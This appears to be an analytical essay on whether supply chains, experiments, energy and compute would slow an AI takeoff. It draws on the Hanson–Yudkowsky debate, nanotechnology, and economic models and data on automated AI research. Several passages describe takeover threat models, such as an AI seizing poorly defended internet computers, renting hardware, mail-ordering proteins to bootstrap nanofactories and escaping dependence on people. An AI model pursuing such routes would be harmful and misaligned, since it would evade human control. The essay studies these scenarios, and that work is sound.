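1. To change the physical world greatly, a superintelligence needs knowledge that nobody has yet, and some of it can come only from experiments.
2. Some of those experiments take a fixed time, however fast the experimenter thinks.
3. Using the knowledge takes chips, energy, materials and machines, and producing these takes time and still more machines.
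4. A system that makes everything for itself is much less productive than one that trades with a large, specialised economy.
5. A system that trades can grow only as fast as its suppliers can deliver, and they share in its gains or may refuse to sell.

Premises 1 and 2 are about knowledge, 3 is about production, and 4 and 5 are about trade. The speed version of the critique requires only the first three. The power version requires all five, because it includes the claim that an AI can't end its dependence on people by producing everything itself.

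All five are probably true today. The dispute is over how long they would stay true once a very intelligent system was trying to get around them.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on in 2008

Hanson returned to the subject in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts and many of the comments. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving its own tools and keeps the improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work.

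The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the first computer mouse most of them had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have saved it, because good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of users and builders.

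Yudkowsky's essay "Total Nano Domination" explains Engelbart's failure in a way that is close to the supply-chain critique. Engelbart had to buy his chips and electricity, so he couldn't use his improved tools to make them better or cheaper. Yudkowsky argued that a group's gains compound only through the work it does itself. He guessed that if someone had sent a modern computer back to 1950, even the Soviet Union couldn't have used it to take over the world, because it would have had no factories to make more of its chips.

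He thought a nanofactory would be different. This hypothetical machine builds things atom by atom, including copies of itself, and in Yudkowsky's phrase it "swallows its own supply chain". An owner who also had designs for weapons and power plants might be able to take over the world, and a lack of factories would not stop them.

Yudkowsky then argued against the most dramatic version of his own scenario. Self-replication comes in degrees. A machine might make 25%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from outside. Many countries could therefore approach full self-replication together, without any one of them suddenly achieving it. Even a country that got there a week before the others would have to design weapons or some other means of governing. He was willing to believe that nanotechnology would develop gradually and that nobody would gain a sudden advantage from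 it.

Yudkowsky worried most about very fast minds arriving after nanofactories. Suppose one country copies human researchers into computers, where they think 10,000 times as fast as people, and its rivals are fifty minutes behind. The copies get almost a year of thinking time before the rivals start. Today, a laboratory that designs a 50% better chip still has to wait for somebody to build a factory. With nanofactories, the country could use the design almost at once, and its researchers would think even faster. He concluded that races between systems become less stable as the systems depend less on outside suppliers.

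Hanson agreed that factories would gradually become more automatic, but denied that this would make them self-sufficient, since each group might automate one stage of production and ship its output to the others. Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary computer does most of its own calculations, even though sending them to distant specialised machines would cost almost nothing. He said that the comparison proved nothing, and it has since become much less convincing, because when people use an AI system now, their computers usually send the request to a distant data centre full of specialised chips.

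### Where they parted

Yudkowsky divided technologies into three groups by how easily one participant can pull ahead. In the first, nobody can pull ahead even by keeping secrets. In the second, a participant can pull ahead through secrecy, but sharing prevents it. In the third, a single discovery can give one participant the option of taking over the world even after everyone has shared their earlier work. He placed nanotechnology in the second group and AI in the third.

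Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, described how an AI might grow without waiting for factories. It could take over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rent more machines, and expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. It might also use the hardware better, because nobody yet knew how to turn the speed of electronic circuits into fast thinking. Yudkowsky guessed that a moderately sized computer cluster could think much faster than a person. He also suspected that a desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly comparable to a human one, though he called this an eyeball estimate not based on real numbers.

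If he was right about the hardware, a shortage of chips would hardly matter, because the world already had far more than the AI needed. Current evidence suggests that a shortage would matter, since companies train their best models on many thousands of specialised chips, each vastly more powerful than a 1996 desktop, and still want more. But this doesn't show that the best possible program would need so many.

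Yudkowsky had a more general argument that a takeoff was unlikely to happen on a human timescale. He thought a self-improving process would either soon run out of improvements or improve ever faster, and that anything in between would require an oddly exact law of diminishing returns.

One commenter objected that Yudkowsky's own equation, dy/dt = my, where y is the system's ability and m is a constant, contained no keyhole. It has the same form as Bostrom's equation with constant recalcitrance, and the doubling time could be an hour or a decade depending on m. Yudkowsky would answer that the real process is unlikely to follow this equation exactly. But if every round of improvement has to wait for a factory, as in the modified version of Hutter's example, the process will stay on a human timescale, because people built the factories and still run them. Other commenters similarly argued that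 the AI would have to test its ideas and would rely on people to make its parts for some time. The keyhole is narrow only if the AI can do without the human economy from the start.

Hanson found the speed hardest to believe. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI went from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week, and Hanson knew of nothing in past growth that suggested an ability could double in an hour. He also doubted that one number for "smarts" could describe what many different AIs could do.

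Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to the central disagreement in the comments on a post about manufacturing on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI could get nanotechnology by ordering a few custom proteins by mail. Hanson replied that this assumed extreme intelligence. He said a week-old machine that had had no other effect on the world would have to know enough to turn those proteins into an industry more powerful than everyone else's combined. Another commenter thought an AI that brilliant might need to order only a single gene, but expected AI to be everywhere long before then, so a single AI in a basement would no longer stand out.

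Hanson and Yudkowsky were both partly wrong about how AI would develop. Hanson expected copies of human brains to bring the great change, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, as Astral Codex Ten points out. Yudkowsky imagined a small team might build an AI in secret on modest hardware. Instead, the leading AI companies have become some of the world's largest buyers of chips, and they watch one another closely.

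### Why so much depends on nanotechnology

In Yudkowsky's story, the AI needs nanotechnology because buying things from people is too slow. In a later interview, he said that such an AI would not be content to work through people and would want fast, reliable infrastructure of its own. A general-purpose assembler would provide it. If the assembler could copy itself from common substances such as air and water, using sunlight for power, it would not need mines, chip factories or shipping. The argument's premises about production and trade would then both fail, leaving only those about knowledge.

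A stock of assemblers could also grow very quickly. It would take about forty doublings to go from a millionth of a gram to a tonne, or less than two days if each doubling took an hour. Bacteria can divide faster than that when they have plenty of food, but nobody knows whether an assembler could.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed such machines in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and worked out much of the theory in *Nanosystems* (1992). A molecular device would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on a growing object to control where each bond formed. According to Hanson, Drexler first described tiny factories that would roam the landscape like bacteria and feed on whatever they found. He later preferred general-purpose factories the size of a refrigerator, which would make ordinary goods from designs and a few standard chemicals.

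Placing atoms exactly is only part of making manufacturing cheap. Hanson (2003), in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, separated the assumption that atomic precision becomes cheap from the assumption that general-purpose plants replace most specialised ones. In his earlier figures, manufacturing made up about 15% of economic output, and the machines and buildings for it about 5%. If precision made only the machines and buildings cheap, the economy would save at most that 5%. Saving the rest would also require automating quality control, waste handling and repairs inside a single device, which Hanson thought would take AI far beyond anything that existed then.

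Even if such a device existed, it might not make sense to put one in every home. *Whither Manufacturing?*, a discussion of Hanson's post on the subject, summarises his view that where goods are made depends on economies of scale, which nanotechnology doesn't abolish. A reader replied that local plants would deliver within hours and need no warehouses, and expected every small city to have one or two.

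The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that assemblers could not work. He thought that controlling a reaction would take many tiny "fingers" to hold all the atoms involved, and there would not be room for them. He also thought that atoms would bond to the fingers and be hard to release in the right place. Drexler replied that his machines would not need fingers for every atom, and that cells already contain devices that build proteins from molecular parts without them.

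When Drexler and Smalley exchanged letters in 2003, Smalley answered that the cell's devices work in water and could never make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said he was proposing different machines that would work without water. Living cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, but no cell can make any product on demand. Yudkowsky himself warned against taking much comfort from cells' self-replication, because evolution builds it into everything, which doesn't make it easy for engineers.

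Nobody has built a general assembler. Scientists can push single atoms into place with a fine probe, fold DNA into chosen shapes and design new proteins, all of which might be steps toward one. A panel of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate such manufacturing might become. Treder (2005) had written in *A Time to Prepare* that it "almost certainly will" exist by 2020. The word "nanotechnology" has come to mean little more than the chemistry of small particles, according to Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing*.

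This record is hard to interpret because few people have tried. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) reported that the subject got little explicit attention from academics, though related fields were active. A superintelligence might therefore make quick progress on a neglected problem, or it might meet the same obstacles that kept experts away. Yudkowsky's own doubts about *Nanosystems* concerned debugging. He thought Drexler had been cautious everywhere except in assuming that any failed part would fail at once, visibly and without harming anything else. Finding out how a new machine fails takes experiments, so Kelly's objection applies to the technology that is supposed to remove Hanson's.

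In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, people first build what AI tells them to, then robots run the factories, and nanotechnology takes over last. An AI would therefore need ordinary supply chains for years before it could replace them. Yudkowsky's story depends on nanotechnology coming first. Its early arrival is one of the most important assumptions in the case for a sudden takeover, because few other technologies would let an AI skip so many stages.

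### The energy bill

Jacob Cannell, who writes about computing and the brain, used a calculation in 2023 to show how much Yudkowsky's view relies on nanotechnology. Suppose that the best possible AI on current chips needs 10 graphics processors (GPUs, the usual chips for AI) and 10 kilowatts to match one human brain, and that an AI needs the brainpower of ten billion people to overpower humanity. It would then need 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts.

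The world generates roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 3.5 terawatts. Cannell's AI would therefore use nearly thirty times as much electricity as the world does now, and about five times as much energy as people get from all sources, including oil and gas. No one could build that in months or even years. But if nanotechnology made computing a million times more efficient, as Cannell understood Yudkowsky to expect, the AI would need only 100,000 GPU-equivalents and 100 megawatts, about as much power as one large data centre uses.

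People who replied to Cannell objected mainly to the figure of ten billion human equivalents. One said that nobody he knew would defend it, that it was probably at least 100,000 times too high, and that even ten million would likely be enough. Most people spend their time driving, stacking shelves or relaxing, and almost none are trying to improve computers. The power needed for each equivalent could also fall. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it must be physically possible to match one with 20 watts of hardware, though not necessarily with chips. The table shows how much the answer depends on these two assumptions.

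| Human equivalents | Power for each | Total power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10 kilowatts (Cannell's assumption) | 100 terawatts |
| 10 billion | 20 watts (a human brain) | 200 gigawatts |
| 10 billion | 0.01 watts (a millionfold gain) | 100 megawatts |
| 10 million | 10 kilowatts | 100 gigawatts |
| 100,000 | 10 kilowatts | 1 gigawatt |

A gigawatt is roughly the output of one nuclear reactor, so energy would hardly be an obstacle in the last case. Cannell accepted that taking over the world might need less brainpower than he had assumed, but he was estimating the work needed to invent a much better kind of computing hardware. He thought this would be comparable to all the thought that has gone into today's chip factories. He also thought powerful nanotechnology was unlikely. A millionfold gain would require hardware 2,000 times as efficient as the brain, and nobody has shown that this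 is possible.

The calculation is a good argument against the possibility of an AI quickly outthinking all of civilisation on existing hardware, but it has little force against the possibility of a smaller AI gaining power some other way.

### Scaling up every component

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that automated researchers would compress a decade of progress in AI algorithms into a year or less, and that huge investments in computing and then in robots would follow. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder raised a broader objection, much like the Nautilus article's, that every component has to be scaled up together. Building more robots requires more motors, which require more copper and magnets, and those require more mines and power stations.

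If a robot has a thousand components, and the makers of 999 of them can double their output in a month while the maker of the last one needs two years, robot production can't double for two years. Even a very intelligent planner can't shorten that wait unless it can change the design or find more of that part elsewhere.

The planner can often get around a shortage of parts. If robots use 1% of the world's electric motors, robot makers could in principle increase production almost a hundredfold by outbidding other customers, without any new motor factories. They can also redesign a robot to use less of whatever is scarce. Hossenfelder's objection is therefore strongest for parts that have few other uses and no good substitutes, such as ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which chipmakers already buy in full.

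### Amodei's list of limits

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a position between Hossenfelder and Yudkowsky in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He imagined millions of copies of an AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and worked ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He rejected the idea that it would transform the world in seconds or days, but also the idea that it would add little because data or society would hold it back. Economists ask how much a farm gains from one more worker when it has no more land. Amodei wanted people to ask in the same way how much they gain from more intelligence when everything else stays the same, and he listed five things that limit the gain:

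- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a certain rate, and so experiments on them take time.
- Some questions need data that nobody has. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, clinical trials and their own habits.
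- Physical laws set limits that nobody can break, such as the speed of light.

The first two are Kelly's points about knowledge. Amodei adds chaos, which can prevent prediction even with plentiful data, and human rules, which an AI could break if it were willing to. He discusses trade less than Hanson does, perhaps because his AI works with people and has no reason to become independent of them.

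Amodei expected AI to face severe bottlenecks at first and then find ways around many of them. If experiments on animals are slow, an AI might develop better experiments on cells in a dish. He thought only physical laws would remain impossible to get around. He predicted that AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, about ten times the normal rate.

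The tenfold speedup Amodei predicts would change medicine more in a decade than most people have seen in their lives. But he assumed millions of researchers who each work at least ten times as fast as a person, and they would speed up biology by far more than ten times if thinking were all that mattered. He evidently believes they would spend most of their time waiting. He based the figure on judgement rather than a calculation, and it applies to biology, where much of the work can go only as fast as living things grow and react. AI researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but they do need chips to run their experiments.

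## Economic models and data on AI research when chips are scarce

A software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed, could stall in two ways. Good ideas might become so hard to find that even a fast-growing population of AI researchers would make slower and slower progress. Or the researchers might have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. Economists have modeled both problems, and since 2025 some have tried to fit these models to data from AI companies.

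### How quickly ideas run out

When AI software becomes twice as efficient, it needs half as much computing to reach the same level of ability, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Economists describe how hard further progress is with r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

To double efficiency once, researchers have to multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). But if AIs do all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the amount of research they do per month. Each doubling therefore takes

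2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the second takes less than five, the third less than four, and infinitely many doublings would take about 29 months in total. At r = 1, every doubling takes six months. At r = 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress never stops but keeps slowing down. A thousandfold gain in efficiency, or about ten doublings, would take 26 months at r = 1.5, five years at r = 1 and almost 27 years at r = 0.7. Hutter's example, in which each doubling took half as long as the last, is the extreme case where ideas don't get any harder to find.

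Hutter accepted that in practice some physical limit would end the infinite series. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a LessWrong post, predicts that progress will get harder as software approaches the theoretical limit of its hardware.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought put it at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and the whole series takes about four and a half years if the first doubling takes six months. At 3.6, the series takes just over 15 months. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, so progress slows sharply from the start. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their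 estimates also fell on both sides of 1, and they warned that the measures of research effort and results were very imperfect.

A simple calculation shows why the answer is so uncertain. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) used a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year, and estimated that research staff and computing for experiments had each roughly tripled every year too, which makes r almost exactly 1. Other estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still tripled every year, r would be 0.37 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end.

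### Adding a fixed stock of chips

The formula for r treats thinking as the only thing that AI research needs, and leaves out the chips for experiments. Economists often describe a process with two inputs by means of a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Here K is the stock of chips for experiments, L is research labour, and F is the effective research effort, which sets the pace of progress. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra labour makes up for a shortage of chips. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(KL).

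Suppose that K stays at 1 while AI raises L from 1 to 1,000. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and F is 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), so a thousand times as much labour only doubles the pace of research. At an elasticity of 1, the pace rises about 32-fold (the square root of 1,000). At an elasticity of 2, it rises 266-fold.

If the elasticity is below 1, the pace of research also has a ceiling, however much labour is added. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, calculated this ceiling for several values of ρ. The table lists these ceilings and adds the pace with a thousand times the labour.

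| Elasticity (σ) | ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 0 | 32 times | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 266 times | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies for an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips. If the elasticity is above 1, software progress can keep accelerating as long as r is above 1, just as if chips didn't matter. If the elasticity is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight in the formula. If labour and chips have equal weights, an r measured while companies were adding both people and chips would have to exceed 2. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort eventually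 approaches its ceiling and diminishing returns slow progress, unless each discovery makes later ones so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

But an explosion that eventually ends can still be very fast while it lasts. At a ceiling of 32, AI would make a year's worth of ordinary progress in about eleven days, compared with six months at a ceiling of 2. A supply-chain critic therefore has to argue that the elasticity is well below 1, because a value only slightly below 1 would do little to slow a takeoff's early stages.

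### Can factories tell us about laboratories?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argued for a value well below 1, citing an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, a value of 0.7 would limit the speedup to about sixfold. Epoch acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research.

Davidson doubts that figures from manufacturing are much of a guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate them from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas a software explosion could increase research labour by a factor of many thousands. The data also covers only the effect of adding workers, while AIs could also become cleverer and think faster. When two forecasters asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone in a laboratory were as good as its best employee, the median guess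 was that progress would be six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that the quality of researchers matters a great deal.

His other arguments are about how people adapt to a shortage. Economists tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to find methods that suit the labour and machines they have. A factory might need decades for this, but fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones early, or work on methods that need little computing, and only one of these routes would have to succeed. A washing-machine factory has much less room for such improvements.

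Davidson concludes from these arguments that any ceiling below 10 is implausible, and that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He relies on conversations with AI researchers and on his own sense of what unlimited clever labour could do, so a sceptic could still accept a low ceiling. He also says that values in this range give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high, because ρ = 0 already gives three times the pace of ρ = −0.2 with 1,000 times the labour, and sixteen times the pace with 100,000 times the labour.

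Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that AI could increase effective training compute (computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. He called these numbers very tentative. So even someone who thinks the economic objection is weak can consider a very large software explosion less likely than not.

### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in AI research directly. They collected data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They assumed that AI itself contributed no research labour in this period, though they considered 2024 a borderline case.

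Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Computing has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If chips can easily do the work of people, companies should respond by buying a lot more computing per researcher. If each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing, the ratio shouldn't change. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted the equation

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant,

where K is research computing, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of computing.

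The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, if wages double relative to the price of computing, a company buys six times as much computing per employee. Chips and researchers would then be good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

As AI models get bigger, researchers may need larger experiments to learn something useful about the latest model. To account for this, they replaced the amount of research computing with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, meaning experiments roughly the size of the company's largest training runs. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, no amount of extra labour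 speeds up research unless the number of large experiments also grows.

The two versions give different results because only one of them treats research as having become cheaper. Spending on computing has grown faster than spending on staff. One version uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell, so the extra spending looks like companies switching to the cheaper input. The other uses the price of one large experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so much. The extra spending then looks like companies paying more for something they couldn't do without.

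Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Test | Elasticity, computing | Elasticity, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this isn't quite right. A different calculation of computing prices lowers the elasticity in the first column to 0.89, and an elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on how much research can speed up. The practical difference may be modest, since with equal weights that ceiling is about 300-fold. The estimate for 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1, so the more recent data can't rule out a ceiling either.

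The measurements are also poor. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research computing for every three on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. By contrast, Epoch estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the other 90% went into experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a public model.

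An error in the ratio would be harmless if it were off by the same factor every year, because the method relies on changes, but nobody knows whether that factor stayed the same. This matters most for the version with frontier experiments, where assuming a constant ratio also makes the number of such experiments constant. That version fits the data almost perfectly, but this isn't reassuring, because training compute then appears on both sides of the equation. Whitfill and Wu say that this estimate could be badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research, and they had to guess which chips some companies were using. Both later worked on Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

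### Do experiments have to be large?

Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If they can, the first version is closer, and an AI company could run a growing number of useful experiments on the same chips as its algorithms became more efficient. Otherwise, better algorithms wouldn't increase that number, because they improve the experiments and the largest models by the same proportion.

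Davidson argues that AI progress doesn't need large experiments. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer large experiments. If progress depended on them, it should have slowed, and it didn't. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, at which no number of additional researchers could have made up for the missing experiments. It is much weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, because the leading companies were also doubling or tripling their staff every year.

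However, Cunningham and colleagues discuss a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms for the first stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some discoveries apparently help only large models. In the extreme case, the size of a company's training runs would limit how good its algorithms could be. Better ideas would then raise ability up to a certain point, after which the company would have to wait for more chips, no matter how many ideas its AIs had. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their employers kept building larger ones. If chips became scarce, they might look for other kinds of improvements and find them.

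An experiment could provide better evidence than past spending. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its teams random amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI agents as the labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, and twice both. As of September 2026, no company had published such data.

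### Measurements from 2026

The models describe a future in which AI does all the research. By 2026, AI was doing enough research for economists to ask whether the feedback was already strong enough to sustain itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code from chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files.

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress speeds up without any more people or chips. For this to happen, the product of three numbers has to exceed 1:

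r × (growth in research effort per unit of AI ability) × (growth in AI ability per unit of efficiency)

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. In past data, a model gained about one point when the computing behind it rose by roughly 15%, and they assume that algorithms 15% more efficient have the same effect. If r is 1, progress accelerates when an extra point of ability raises research effort by more than 15%, because the next 15% improvement then comes sooner than the last. If an extra point raises research effort by less than that, progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

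To estimate how much each point raises research productivity, they compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher. In between, Anthropic's engineers said in a company survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain in research productivity over the same 16 points.

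The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely too high. In a survey by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold figure also covers only the engineers' own work. If labour accounts for about a third of the cost of research, as one estimate for training AI models suggests, and the elasticity is 1, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point, far below 15%.

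The loop may also be stronger than 9% suggests, because this figure is an average and AI's contribution has probably grown faster as models improved. If the first ten points had raised productivity by 30%, for example, the last six would have had to raise it by about 21% each to reach the fourfold gain. The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on r. It drops to about 7% if efficiency grows tenfold a year, which makes r 2.1, but is about 42% if efficiency grows only 1.5-fold.

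In a METR (2026) note, Cunningham and Whitfill called their calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The best available calculation suggests that AI research had not begun a runaway acceleration by the middle of 2026, but it depends on one company's survey of its own staff and on a value of r that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

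Other figures suggest that AI was doing more of the work, but they don't show how much faster progress became. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The AI may have become much more useful, but OpenAI was also using far more computing to get the result. Anthropic compared the choices that people and Claude made at decision points in AI research. It reported that its best model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. Both companies measured their own products and stand to gain if investors believe the results.

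In published tests, AI models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they did badly at complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues think this unevenness could produce a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows again. For example, suppose training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a thousand times as efficient, the total computing needed falls by only about half.

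The gains from improving low-level GPU code are also limited. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, perfect code can at most double the speed. A company could therefore automate a large part of its research, see a sudden improvement and then return to its old growth rate. However, other kinds of algorithm have improved by many orders of magnitude, and AI progress could keep accelerating if AI became good at finding those improvements. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where checking whether an idea works takes few resources, as with faster code, and smaller ones in designing new kinds of model.

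A runaway loop might also stay narrow. An AI could keep getting better at optimising algorithms without getting much better at running a company or building a power station, if those abilities depend on data that nobody has collected. By the definitions used earlier, this would be at most a partial capability takeoff, and would have very little impact at first.

### From research to the whole economy

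Economists use the same mathematics to study whether AI could make the whole economy grow explosively. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed many such models and found outcomes ranging from a moderate acceleration in growth to output approaching infinity in finite time. The result depends largely on what AI can automate.

If machines replace people in producing goods, economic growth no longer depends on population growth. Suppose every three dollars' worth of machines produces one dollar of output a year, the machines need no workers and never wear out, and people invest 30% of output in more machines. The economy then grows by 10% a year indefinitely, even if nobody invents anything. If people invested all output, it would grow by a third each year, which is this economy's von Neumann growth rate. If machines also do research and make one another more productive, growth can accelerate.

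The main objection from within economics is that some tasks will be hard to automate. Philippe Aghion and his colleagues showed that such tasks can limit growth even when machines do nearly everything else. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call these tasks weak links. In their model, AI speeds up growth, but very slowly, because output still depends on tasks that people do, and people improve much more slowly than machines.

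Weak links limit output, but the limit may be high. If people still have to do a tenth of all work, and machines do the rest at no cost, output can rise up to tenfold once everyone has moved to the remaining tenth. That is growth of 26% a year if it takes a decade, but only 2.3% a year if it takes a century, so the speed of automation matters as much as the number of tasks left. The limit applies only while the remaining tasks are essential and have not been automated.

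Erdil and Besiroglu wrote *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) at Epoch, before they helped found Mechanize. The paper reviews three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. It defines explosive growth as world output in one year exceeding its previous peak by more than 30%. At 30% a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years, so even explosive growth could count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

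Erdil and Besiroglu's first argument is about increasing returns. In past data for the American economy, doubling research effort produced only about 0.32 doublings of productivity. This is the equivalent of r for the whole economy, and at 0.32, growth from research alone would quickly fade. But AI would also let the economy build more workers, in the form of chips and robots. Erdil and Besiroglu describe output as AK^β, where A is productivity, K is the stock of machines and β is how much output responds to more machines. Growth accelerates if 0.32 + β is greater than 1. This condition holds easily if doubling the machines doubles output, which means β is 1, and it still holds if β is 0.7. Land or minerals that nobody can produce more of would lower β, so a critic who relies on these limits has to argue that they push β below 0.68.

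Erdil and Besiroglu also considered an economy without any new technology, in which people invest in digital workers. They found that it would grow by more than 30% a year if

cost of one digital worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where s is the share of output that people invest. Like Davidson, they worked from chip prices and a rough figure for the brain's computing, and they put the cost of the hardware for one worker at about $15,000. The economy would then have to invest only about 20% of its output, which many countries already do. Delays of a few years between investing the money and getting the workers would lower the growth rate only slightly.

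This result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power, which could easily be off by a factor of ten. If a digital worker needed ten times as much hardware, it would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest all of its output.

Their remaining argument is that automating many tasks within a few years would raise output very sharply, even if growth later fell back. The example of the remaining tenth works the same way.

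Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that none of the nine objections was decisive. They took regulation seriously, but thought governments would probably have to coordinate worldwide for a long time to prevent explosive growth. They criticised many of the other objections as vague. For example, people who say that energy or land will hold growth back rarely say at what growth rate this would happen. The complaint also applies to much of the supply-chain critique, which tends to list necessary inputs without estimating how fast each could grow. Even so, Erdil and Besiroglu thought the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 were only about even.

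Current economic data can't test these models because AI still replaces only a small part of human work. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These answers are evidence against an impact takeoff having already begun, but they are poor evidence about an AI that could replace most workers.

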